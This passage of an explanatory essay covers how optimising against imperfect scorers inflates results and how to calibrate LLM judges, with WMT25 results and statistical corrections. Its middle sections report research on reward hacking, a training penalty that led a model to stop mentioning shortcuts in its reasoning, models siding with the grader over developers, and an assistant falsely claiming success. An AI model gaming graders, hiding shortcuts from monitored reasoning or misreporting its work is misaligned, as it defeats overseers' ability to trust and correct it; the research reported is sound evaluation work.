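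Kwa and colleagues were mainly interested in a common safeguard. Developers often train a language model to raise a reward, but subtract a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The penalty is based on the *KL divergence*:

D = Σ P(x) log(P(x) / Q(x))

Here P(x) is the trained model's probability of producing output x, and Q(x) is the original model's. Suppose one in a million of the original model's outputs exploits a fault in the scorer and gets 10,000 points too many. A trained model that produces such an output once in a thousand replies, and otherwise behaves as before, raises its average score by about 10 points. Its KL divergence is only about 0.006, compared with 0.19 for a model that always gives the better of two ordinary replies. The penalty would therefore hardly discourage this behaviour.

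With heavy-tailed error, there is always some model with as high a reward and as low a divergence as anyone chooses. Training might not find it, though, and Kwa and colleagues think other outcomes are more likely under the usual penalty. They also tested two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The scores looked approximately normal on most of their tests, and they found nothing extreme when they searched for high-scoring text. This suggests the errors were light-tailed, at least in those two small models.

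Developers can prevent this catastrophe by capping the reward, and most benchmark scores already have a maximum. But a cap is only partial protection, because if a trick earns full marks and no genuine solution does, strict selection will return only the trick.

### A translation system that led on automatic scores

At the 2025 WMT translation competition, Shy-hunyuan-MT, a system with only 7 billion parameters, did better on automatic scores than with human raters. Before the human ratings were ready, the organisers published a preliminary ranking, which for most language pairs combined two LLM judges with three scorers trained to predict human ratings. Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in this ranking for every language pair except English to Bhojpuri.

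*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that people ranked the system considerably lower. These are its human ranks in the 16 language pairs that people evaluated, each with 18 to 21 entries. A range means that the ratings did not clearly separate the system from its neighbours.

| Language pair | Human rank |
|---|---|
| English to Korean | 1–3 |
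| English to Italian | 1–4 |
| English to Czech | 2 |
| English to Russian | 2 |
| Czech to Ukrainian | 2–3 |
| English to Chinese | 2–4 |
| English to Serbian | 2–4 |
| Japanese to Chinese | 3–7 |
| English to Ukrainian | 4–5 |
| Czech to German | 4–7 |
| English to Icelandic | 5 |
| English to Estonian | 5–6 |
| English to Maasai | 6 |
| English to Japanese | 8–12 |
| English to Egyptian Arabic | 11–16 |
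| English to Bhojpuri | 19 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with human raters, finishing in the top group for 14 of the 16 pairs.

The organisers suggest that the gap may come from how the developers trained Shy-hunyuan-MT. They used reinforcement learning to raise its scores from XCOMET-XXL and from GEMBA, a method that prompts a language model to judge translations. Much of the preliminary ranking was based on similar metrics, XCOMET-XL and GEMBA with different language models as judges.

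Other developers optimise without changing the model, through *reranking*. Their system writes, say, 100 translations of a passage, a scorer rates them all, and the system submits the highest-scoring one. This is the same selection as in the simple model, so the chosen translation tends to be better than average and overrated. If the organisers then evaluate it with the same scorer or a similar one, the scoring errors that helped it get chosen also inflate its final score.

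Kocmi and colleagues had warned in their preliminary report that its ranking might favour systems that used reranking, and said that the human results would replace it. They combined several scorers to reduce the problem, but acknowledged that trained scorers tend to agree with one another and that entrants might also have optimised for LLM judges. Other systems showed similar drops in the final results, and at least some of them had used automatic scorers in training or reranking.

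The two worst results in the table are weaker evidence about optimisation than the others. For Egyptian Arabic, systems tended to write standard Arabic instead of the dialect, a mistake that some automatic scorers are likely to fail to detect whether or not anyone has optimised for them. For Bhojpuri, the automatic ranking also placed Shy-hunyuan-MT well down the list, so there was little disagreement to explain.

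Shy-hunyuan-MT was still a good translator after optimisation. It was the best system in ten language pairs among those limited to public training data and at most 20 billion parameters. Without results for the same system before reinforcement learning, we can't tell how much of that success came from the training. Its high automatic scores reflected real quality but greatly overstated its lead.

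### Reward models and the turning point

Researchers had studied the same problem in chatbots a few years earlier. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, developers first train a *reward model* to predict which outputs people prefer, then train a language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores more highly. Gao and colleagues investigated how far this second stage of training could go before it did harm.

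Collecting human ratings throughout would have been expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its labels and optimised outputs for the smaller models' scores. The scores that they optimised kept rising. The gold score rose too at first, then levelled off and eventually fell. When they optimised by picking the best of several outputs, the gold score followed a simple curve:

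R = d(α − βd)

R is the gain in the gold score, d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, α is how fast the gold score rises at first, and β is how strongly the errors lower it. With invented values of 1 for α and 0.1 for β, the gain peaks at 2.5 when d is 5 and returns to zero when d is 10.

Independent normal errors can't produce that fall, because they never make stricter selection harmful. Heavy-tailed errors could, but the reward models that Kwa and colleagues later tested seemed to have light tails. More likely, the errors depend on the target. For instance, a reward model may give padded answers higher scores even though the padding makes them worse. Kwa and colleagues say that independence seems to fail in practice.

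These experiments are now mainly of historical interest. The gold model was itself a proxy for human judgement, and Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model actively. They warned that the curves might not hold for models capable of doing so.

### Shortcuts the model stopped mentioning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task as intended. For example, a model might write code that recognises the test cases instead of solving the problem. Developers are using the written reasoning as a proxy for what the model is doing, and training can make it unreliable, as it can any other proxy.

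*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally also affected what a Google model wrote in its reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, hacking-related terms in the reasoning became 61% less frequent, but solution features that Google associates with hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

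Anyone counting those terms during training would have seen a large improvement. In a comparable run without the penalty on its reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start. This is fairly good evidence that the penalty trained the model to stop mentioning shortcuts. It doesn't show that the penalty made shortcuts more common, since that might have happened anyway. The run was also small and not part of any model Google released. Google cites the run as an example of why it doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning.

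### Siding with the grader

A model can do well in training because it has learned to do what its developers want, or because it has learned to do whatever the grader rewards. Its behaviour is the same in both cases as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a simpler example of the same ambiguity. An AI agent was rewarded for collecting a coin that was always at the right end of a game level, and it learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin.

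To separate the two possibilities, the researchers changed models' beliefs about what the grader wanted by training them further on invented documents. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), the full paper, uses a programming example to explain why changing only that belief would not have been enough. If a model comes to believe that the grader prefers one way of writing a loop and starts writing loops that way, it might be trying to please the grader, or it might have inferred that users prefer the same style. The researchers therefore taught each model that the grader wanted one thing and that users or developers wanted another, then recorded whose preference it followed.

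They applied this test to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single training run. Later versions sided more with the grader. The run was for building capabilities and included no safety training, so the result doesn't show how often released models behave this way. It also comes from only one run of an older model. But it is direct evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a model to seek the grader's approval as well as do the task.

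Other models also seem to take the grader into account. *why do models task game* reports that DeepSeek v4 Pro's tendency to game a task depends on its beliefs about oversight, how capable the grader is, and whether partial success earns points. In December 2026, a group from four organisations published a mathematical framework for such changes in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward.

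If that is right, fixing one faulty scorer may not solve the problem. The fix removes the advantage of a model that has learned one particular trick, but a model that has learned to work out what graders reward may look for another loophole.

### Finding where the gains stop

Optimising for a proxy can still improve what we care about. In the simplest model, half of the proxy gain is real. The gold score in Gao and colleagues' experiments rose before it fell. People preferred the search results that an LLM judge had re-ranked, even though the judge overrated them. A developer who refused to use any imperfect score would give up these improvements. The practical problem is noticing when further optimisation stops helping.

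Developers can do this by saving versions of a model during training, called *checkpoints*, and measuring each one in ways that the training did not use. In this invented example, people judge whether 200 of each checkpoint's replies solve the user's problem:

| Checkpoint | Scorer used in training | Held-out scorer | Solved, according to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 58% | 56% |
| 2 | 72% | 66% | 65% |
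| 3 | 80% | 70% | 69% |
| 4 | 86% | 70% | 66% |
| 5 | 91% | 66% | 58% |

The training scorer gives its highest score to checkpoint 5, but people prefer checkpoint 3. With 200 replies per checkpoint, the difference between checkpoints 3 and 4 could easily be chance, while the 11-point drop from 3 to 5 probably isn't. Keeping an earlier checkpoint instead of the last one is called *early stopping*. It works well if the target rises and then falls, as the gold score did, but helps little if the model learns a trick in the first few steps.

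A *held-out scorer* is one that played no part in the optimisation. It should also work differently from the training scorer, because two scorers with the same faults will overrate the same outputs. The WMT results suggest how this can help. For English to Czech, XCOMET-XL scored Shy-hunyuan-MT above Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.639 to 0.574), while GPT-4.1 as a judge scored Gemini higher (91.5 to 89.4). Human raters also put Gemini first. The disagreement between the scorers was visible before anyone had seen the human ratings.

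A held-out scorer also becomes less reliable with repeated use. A team that compares hundreds of versions and always keeps the one with the highest score is optimising for that scorer too, only more slowly. The same applies to human ratings, so a final check should use new tasks, and preferably raters who did not help to choose the model.

Human checks are most informative on the highest-scoring outputs, because selecting for high scores also favours outputs the scorer has overrated. A random sample may contain few of these errors even when they account for most of a winning system's lead. Where there is better evidence than human opinion, such as the shop's payment records in the refund example, developers should use it instead.

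## How can a proxy's errors be measured and corrected?

A scorer that makes mistakes can still give a good estimate of an average if evaluators know how often it makes each kind of mistake. To find out, they compare its scores with better evidence on a sample of outputs. They then use the error rates they find to adjust its scores on the rest, a process called *calibration*.

An automated judge's errors still need to be measured even when it agrees closely with people. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that a judge that is right on 90% of outputs can still put a system's pass rate 10 percentage points too high or too low. The error can go in opposite directions for two systems, so their true scores may need to be more than 20 points apart before the raw ranking is reliable. To reliably rank systems 2 points apart, the judge would have to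 be right on more than 99% of outputs.

### The procedure

Suppose a company wants to know how often its support assistant solves customers' problems, and an LLM judge passes or fails every conversation. Calibration then has seven steps:

1. Define the target. "Solved" might mean that the customer received whatever the company owed them within a week.
2. Draw a random sample of current conversations from each system. Old conversations, or ones that somebody saved because they were interesting, may contain different mistakes.
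3. Have suitable people label the sample before they see the judge's verdicts. Give them the evidence that the target requires, which here includes the payment records.
4. Run the judge on the same sample. For each system, calculate its *sensitivity* (the share of solved conversations that it passes) and its *specificity* (the share of unsolved conversations that it fails).
5. Use these two rates to correct the pass rate on all the conversations.
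6. Report the result with an interval that allows for uncertainty about the judge's error rates as well as chance variation in the conversations.
7. Repeat the procedure when the system, the judge, its prompt or the mix of customers changes.

### Correcting a pass rate

Let θ be the true share of solved conversations. The judge passes some solved conversations correctly and some unsolved ones by mistake, so

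observed pass rate = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

Solving this for θ gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

true rate = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the judge passes 80% of conversations, with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.70, the estimated share of solved conversations is (0.80 + 0.70 − 1)/(0.95 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.50/0.65, or about 77%. If 77 of 100 conversations are solved, the judge passes about 73 of them and about 7 of the 23 unsolved ones, which matches the 80% pass rate.

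Now suppose the company switches to a new model that describes its failures more convincingly. The judge's specificity falls to 0.50, but it still passes 80% of conversations. The estimate is now 0.30/0.45, or 67%. The assistant is 10 points worse, but its score hasn't changed, and an evaluator who reused the old error rates would still report 77%.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this correction for LLM judges. They point out that the raw score is too high for weak systems and too low for strong ones. With the first pair of error rates in the example, it switches from too high to too low at a true rate of 86%. Raw scores therefore tend to make systems look more alike than they are, even if the judge has the same error rates for every system.

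The correction makes the largest relative difference when the thing being counted is rare. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of reviews of scientific papers, used GPT-5.4 to decide whether two reviewers had made the same criticism. The model's estimated sensitivity was 87.1% and specificity 96.8%. At those rates, the formula lowers a raw figure of 5% to about 2%, because most of the apparent matches are false positives, but leaves a raw figure of 20% at 20%. The study's main conclusions were the same with and without the correction.

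### How many labels does it take?

Correction makes a score less biased but also less precise, because the error rates are themselves estimates. According to Lee and colleagues, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ²q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₁ + q₀ − 1)²

Here p is the observed pass rate on n conversations, q₁ is the sensitivity and q₀ is the specificity. People have labelled m₁ solved conversations and m₀ unsolved ones.

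Suppose the judge in the first example graded 2,000 conversations, and people labelled 100 solved and 100 unsolved ones. The estimate of 77% then has a 95% interval from about 70% to 83%. An evaluator who ignored the judge's errors would have reported 80%, with an interval from 78% to 82%. Grading another 10,000 conversations with the judge would narrow the corrected estimate's interval only slightly, since five sixths of that estimate's variance comes from having only 200 labels.

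The formula's denominator contains *Youden's J*, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that passes good and bad outputs equally often. When J is 0, no correction can recover any information from the judge's verdicts. The intervals become very wide as J approaches 0.

Lee and colleagues tested the correction on votes from Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and 10% of the human votes as labels. It reduced the average bias for all six models, and the 95% intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time. But the intervals were 18 to 27 points wide. None of the seven judges they examined on this benchmark was accurate enough for the correction to beat averaging the same number of human votes.

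Under their formula, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs both to be above about 85%, even in the most favourable case, where half of the outputs are good. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark. An evaluator who can afford 200 labels should therefore check whether the judge adds useful information beyond those labels.

### Separate error rates for each system

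Estimating a judge's error rates once and using them for every system would save a lot of labelling, but it can make the results worse than no correction. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows this with two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on biology questions that had an answer key. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen according to the answer key, but the raw verdicts of the judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates widened that deficit to 33 points, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49 points.

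The judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers (J was 0.09) than Qwen's (0.38). The correction divides by J, so when J is small, a modest difference in error rates becomes a large error in the result. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence, but the interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead, too wide to show which model was better.

In mathematics, the judge's J values for the two models were close enough that the difference could have been due to chance. The shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind when the models were almost exactly level. So a small sample that shows no difference in error rates doesn't prove that sharing them is safe. Choosing whichever correction gives the preferred result doesn't solve this problem. Fiedler recommends reporting the sensitivity, specificity and J for each system, with intervals, and making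 a weaker claim if J is low or differs between systems.

### Prediction-powered inference

A different method measures the judge's average error directly, without separating its false passes from its false failures. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed it for scientists who have a few careful measurements and many machine predictions. For an average, the estimator is

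θ̂ = (1/N) Σ fᵢ + (1/n) Σ (Yⱼ − fⱼ)

The first term is the judge's average score on N unlabelled outputs. The second is the average difference between the human label Y and the judge's score f on n labelled outputs.

Suppose a judge passes 80% of 10,000 unlabelled conversations. People label another 200 and find that 154 are solved (77%), while the judge passes 164 of the same 200 (82%). The judge's pass rate is 5 points too high on the labelled sample, so the corrected estimate of the solve rate is 80% minus 5 points, or 75%.

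This works however biased the judge is. If the judge is too generous by 5 points on average, the first term is 5 points too high and the second is 5 points below zero, so the bias cancels. A single estimate can still be off by chance, but the estimates are right on average if the labelled and unlabelled outputs are random samples from the same population.

A better judge makes the estimate more precise. The 95% interval is

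θ̂ ± 1.96 √(σ²_(f−Y)/n + σ²_f/N)

where σ²_(f−Y) is the variance of the judge's errors and σ²_f is the variance of its scores. Suppose the judge wrongly passed 16 of the 200 labelled conversations and wrongly failed 6. The margin is then 4.6 points, compared with 5.8 points for the 200 human labels alone. Getting the same precision from people alone would take about 320 labels.

With a poor judge, σ²_(f−Y) can exceed the variance of the labels, and the method then does worse than ignoring the judge. Later versions avoid this by multiplying the judge's scores by a weight, λ, which shrinks towards zero as the judge becomes less informative, so the estimate relies more on the human labels. In Fiedler's biology comparison, a weighted version correctly put Gemma ahead, though by 15 points instead of 5.

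The Rogan-Gladen correction still works if the share of good outputs changes, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity don't. Prediction-powered inference can fail in that case, because the judge's average error can change with the share of good outputs. The judge with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.70 overestimates the share of solved conversations by 12.5 points in a sample where half are solved, but by only 3 points where 77% are. An evaluator who subtracted the first sample's error from the judge's score on the second would get about 68% instead of 77%. Labeling a new sample of the outputs under evaluation avoids this problem.

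### How much labelling a scorer can save

Evaluators often want to know how much better one system is than another. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) adapts prediction-powered inference to this question. Both systems respond to the same inputs. For each input, the human difference is the first system's human score minus the second's, and the scorer's difference is the same subtraction with automatic scores.

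If unlabelled inputs far outnumber labelled ones, the scorer reduces the human labelling needed by a share of about r², where r is the correlation between the scorer's differences and the human differences. The reduction is 25% at a correlation of 0.5 and 64% at 0.8. This is because the scorer's differences account for a share r² of the variation in the human differences, so human labels are needed only to average out the remaining 1 − r². At a correlation of 0.8, 36 labelled inputs give about the same precision as 100 would without the scorer.

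This is an item-level correlation for one pair of systems, so a system-level correlation of 0.97 doesn't mean a scorer can replace 94% of the labels. The saving is also smaller when unlabelled inputs are limited. With 200 labelled and 800 unlabelled inputs, a correlation of 0.8 reduces the variance by 51% instead of 64%. A scorer whose differences have a correlation of −0.5 with people's differences saves as many labels as one with a correlation of 0.5, because the method can reverse the sign.

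Gao and colleagues tested the method on six datasets from the WMT translation competitions of 2022 to 2024, each with 11 to 17 systems and at least 1,098 inputs with human scores. They repeatedly drew 20 to 200 inputs as the labelled sample and 800 more whose human scores they hid, then compared the estimates with the result for the full dataset. With the LLM judge GEMBA as the only scorer, the 95% intervals contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. The combined method's intervals contained it close to 95% of the time and were narrower than those from human scores alone. Even BLEU narrowed the intervals, though much less than MetricX, a scorer trained on human ratings.

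Scoring the two systems on different inputs increased the combined method's variance by an average of 11% to 167%, depending on the dataset. With very few labels, the standard significance test could report false differences too often, so the paper suggests a permutation test, which doesn't rely on a normal approximation.

The squared correlation also sets the limit that Hardt's essay describes for judging the best systems. Dorner and colleagues prove that, for pass-or-fail scores, an unbiased method that combines a judge's verdicts with a random sample of true labels can be at most as precise as using 1/(1 − r²) times as many labels without the judge. Here r is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. They also prove that r² is at most 0.5 if the judge is right at least half of the time but no more often than the system it is judging. In that case, using the judge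 is at best equivalent to doubling the number of labels.

Suppose a system gets 90 of 100 answers right. A judge catches all 10 wrong answers but also fails 10 right ones. Its verdicts are 90% accurate, yet half of the answers it fails are right, and r² between its verdicts and actual correctness is only 0.44. When wrong answers are rare, a judge has to be extremely accurate for its failing verdicts to be reliable.

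An exception to the limit is a judge that makes half as many mistakes as the system it grades. Adding one could be worth having up to four times as many human labels, and this is realistic where checking an answer is much easier than producing it. In experiments on two benchmarks, MMLU and MT-Bench, the gain from judges' pass-or-fail verdicts stayed below a factor of two, except when leading models graded a much weaker one. Those models are now old, but the proof depends only on how capable the judge is relative to the system, so better judges will not remove the need for human labels if the systems improve as fast.

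### Keeping a calibration up to date

A calibration applies to one version of the scorer, so evaluators should *pin* that version by recording and reusing the exact model, prompt, settings and answer-extraction program, and by avoiding any model name that a provider can redirect to an update. Providers eventually withdraw old models, so pinning only delays the need to recalibrate.

*Anchor items* are a fixed set of outputs with trusted labels, which the evaluator rescores whenever the scorer changes to see how the change affects the measurement. Suppose a judge changes 6 of its 300 verdicts on the anchors when it is run a second time, and an updated judge changes 40 of the original verdicts. The update has clearly altered the measurement, and the labels show whether the judge has become stricter, more lenient or more accurate. Fiedler notes that the evaluator can run a new judge on the existing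 labelled set without collecting new human labels.

Anchors detect changes in the scorer, but they provide little evidence of how accurately it judges a new system. The new system's mistakes may look different from those in the anchor set, as with the model that described its failures more convincingly. Each new system therefore needs its own labelled outputs, some of which can join the anchors. It is also wise to hide part of the anchor set from anyone who writes the judge's prompt, because the judge may otherwise gradually come to fit only the anchors.

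### Several unlike proxies

Using several proxies can expose errors that any one of them would miss, but only if they fail on different outputs. Two judges both pass a bad output with probability

a₁a₂ + ρ√(a₁(1 − a₁)a₂(1 − a₂))

where a₁ and a₂ are the shares of bad outputs that each judge passes and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If each passes 20% and their errors are independent, both pass only 4%. If ρ is 0.36, both pass 9.8%.

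Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, used this formula to test the common advice to choose judges from different developers. They had 15 open models decide whether fixed claims were true, reading the verdicts from the models' internal states. The average error correlation was 0.36 within a family of models and 0.26 across families. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly when the internal states were read another way. A more accurate second judge usually helps more than a less similar one. In the invented example, lowering ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the rate at which both judges err from 9.8% to 8.2%, while halving each judge's error rate instead reduces it to 4.2%.

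Even judges with very different designs can share errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared LLM judges with Jev, a model that returns probabilities for a fixed list of answers instead of text. On Jev's most confident errors, the LLM judges gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. Some of these may not be real errors, because the human raters may have followed unwritten conventions for using the scales. Still, sending Jev's uncertain cases to an LLM judge improved accuracy by at most 2.7 points over the best single judge.

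Combining proxies that use different evidence seems better than combining different models that read the same text. For the support assistant, the company could use a judge that reads the conversation, look for the payment in the shop's records, and count the customers who write again within a week.

When two proxies disagree, at least one must be wrong, so people should audit those cases. They should also read a random sample of the cases where the proxies agree. Suppose a judge and a second proxy disagree on 10% of conversations, and the judge is wrong in half of those, or 5% of all conversations. If the judge is wrong in 4% of the cases where they agree, that adds another 3.6%, which an audit of disagreements alone would miss.

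### What correction leaves in place

Calibration adjusts scores to better match a set of labels, so it can't fix a badly defined target. If a company labels a problem "solved" whenever the customer sounded satisfied, the corrected score will accurately estimate how many customers sounded satisfied, even if some of their problems weren't solved.

The correction can't remove errors in the labels either. Suppose 67 of 100 problems are solved, and the assistant falsely claims success in another 10. Labellers who see only the conversations may mark all 77 as solved. The correction then moves the judge's score towards 77%, and more labels narrow the interval around the wrong number. Lee and colleagues treat human labels as the truth and assume somebody has already resolved any disagreements.

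When raters disagree for good reasons, there may be no single true label to correct scores towards. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025) reports that the usual practice of combining ratings into one label can lead evaluators to select an LLM judge that performs up to 34% worse than one chosen by another method. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) recommends grouping outputs by how much people agreed about them, then comparing the judge with a held-out human rater in each group. On three software engineering benchmarks, the best judges from the original studies scored below that human baseline overall.

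Error rates also don't carry over automatically to a new population. A judge with a specificity of 0.70 on refund requests may have a much lower one on tax questions or in another language. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives a version of the correction that uses separate error rates for different kinds of output. But an average over all requests will still be wrong if a new kind of request appears and nobody has labelled examples of it.

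### Can a known bias be removed without labels?

Many evaluators know that their judge prefers long answers, and try to subtract the preference statistically. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, prove that ordinary comparisons between answers can't supply the necessary information. The usual model says

P(judge prefers A to B) = σ(θ_A − θ_B + c(x_A − x_B))

where θ is quality, x is length, c is the judge's preference for length, and σ is an S-shaped curve. Suppose A is one unit longer than B and wins as often as a total advantage of 1 would predict. Perhaps A is better by 1 and the judge doesn't care about length, or perhaps the answers are equally good and the judge gives a bonus of 1 for length. Both explanations predict the same verdicts. The same trade-off is possible across any number of answers, so more comparisons don't help.

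Statistical corrections for length depend on the assumption that quality and length are unrelated. Such a correction improved results on LLMBar, a test that includes attractive but worse answers, but made them worse on SummEval, where the assumption was false.

Xu and colleagues suggest two remedies. The first is to use at least ten items with trusted labels to check whether the correction improves the ranking. The second is to show the judge a short and a long version of the same content, since any consistent preference between them must be bias. GPT-4o-mini preferred the more elaborate version every time. Position bias is easier to separate from quality, because an evaluator can swap the order of two answers without changing the answers themselves.

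### When people can't judge the target

All these corrections need someone who can tell good outputs from bad ones. For a long proof, an unfamiliar scientific claim or a security review of a huge program, perhaps nobody can do that quickly or reliably. Evaluators can sometimes replace opinion with a better check, such as running the program or waiting for the result of an experiment. They can also build test items whose quality they know. Xu and colleagues, for example, assembled answers from lists of true and false statements, so they knew the correct ranking in advance. This method measures the judge's errors only on constructed answers, which may be easier to grade than real ones.

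Other proposals look for errors without an answer key by checking for contradictions. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) uses the fact that two judges who disagree can't both be right. If two judges each pass or fail 100 answers and disagree on 30, they have made at least 30 mistakes between them, so they can't both be more than 85% accurate. The method never raises a false alarm, assuming that a correct set of verdicts exists. However, it can't identify which judge is wrong or detect mistakes that both judges make.

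To find errors without labels, Gorbett and colleagues use pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. If two models each accept both claims in the same 6 of 100 pairs, they must share at least 6 errors. In one set of tests, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and the check could establish that at least 11% were. But it can't detect a model that accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, because that model is consistent. The check therefore works worst on models that rarely contradict themselves, which are the ones evaluators would most like to use.

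DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) combine several such checks in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* to narrow down the candidate judges before experts get involved. They applied the checks to five judges of an AI coach for dental hygiene students. The checks look for missing or constant scores, compare local judges with commercial ones, and test whether judges favour models from their own family and whether the choice of coach depends on the judge. The checks revealed that some answers had been cut off and that one judge reported hallucinations that no other judge supported.

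Like Regnault's test of thermometers, such a screen checks for agreement, and DeShong and colleagues say that judges can agree and all be inaccurate. They have proposed, but not yet carried out, a final stage in which dental hygiene experts grade the answers without seeing the judges' scores.
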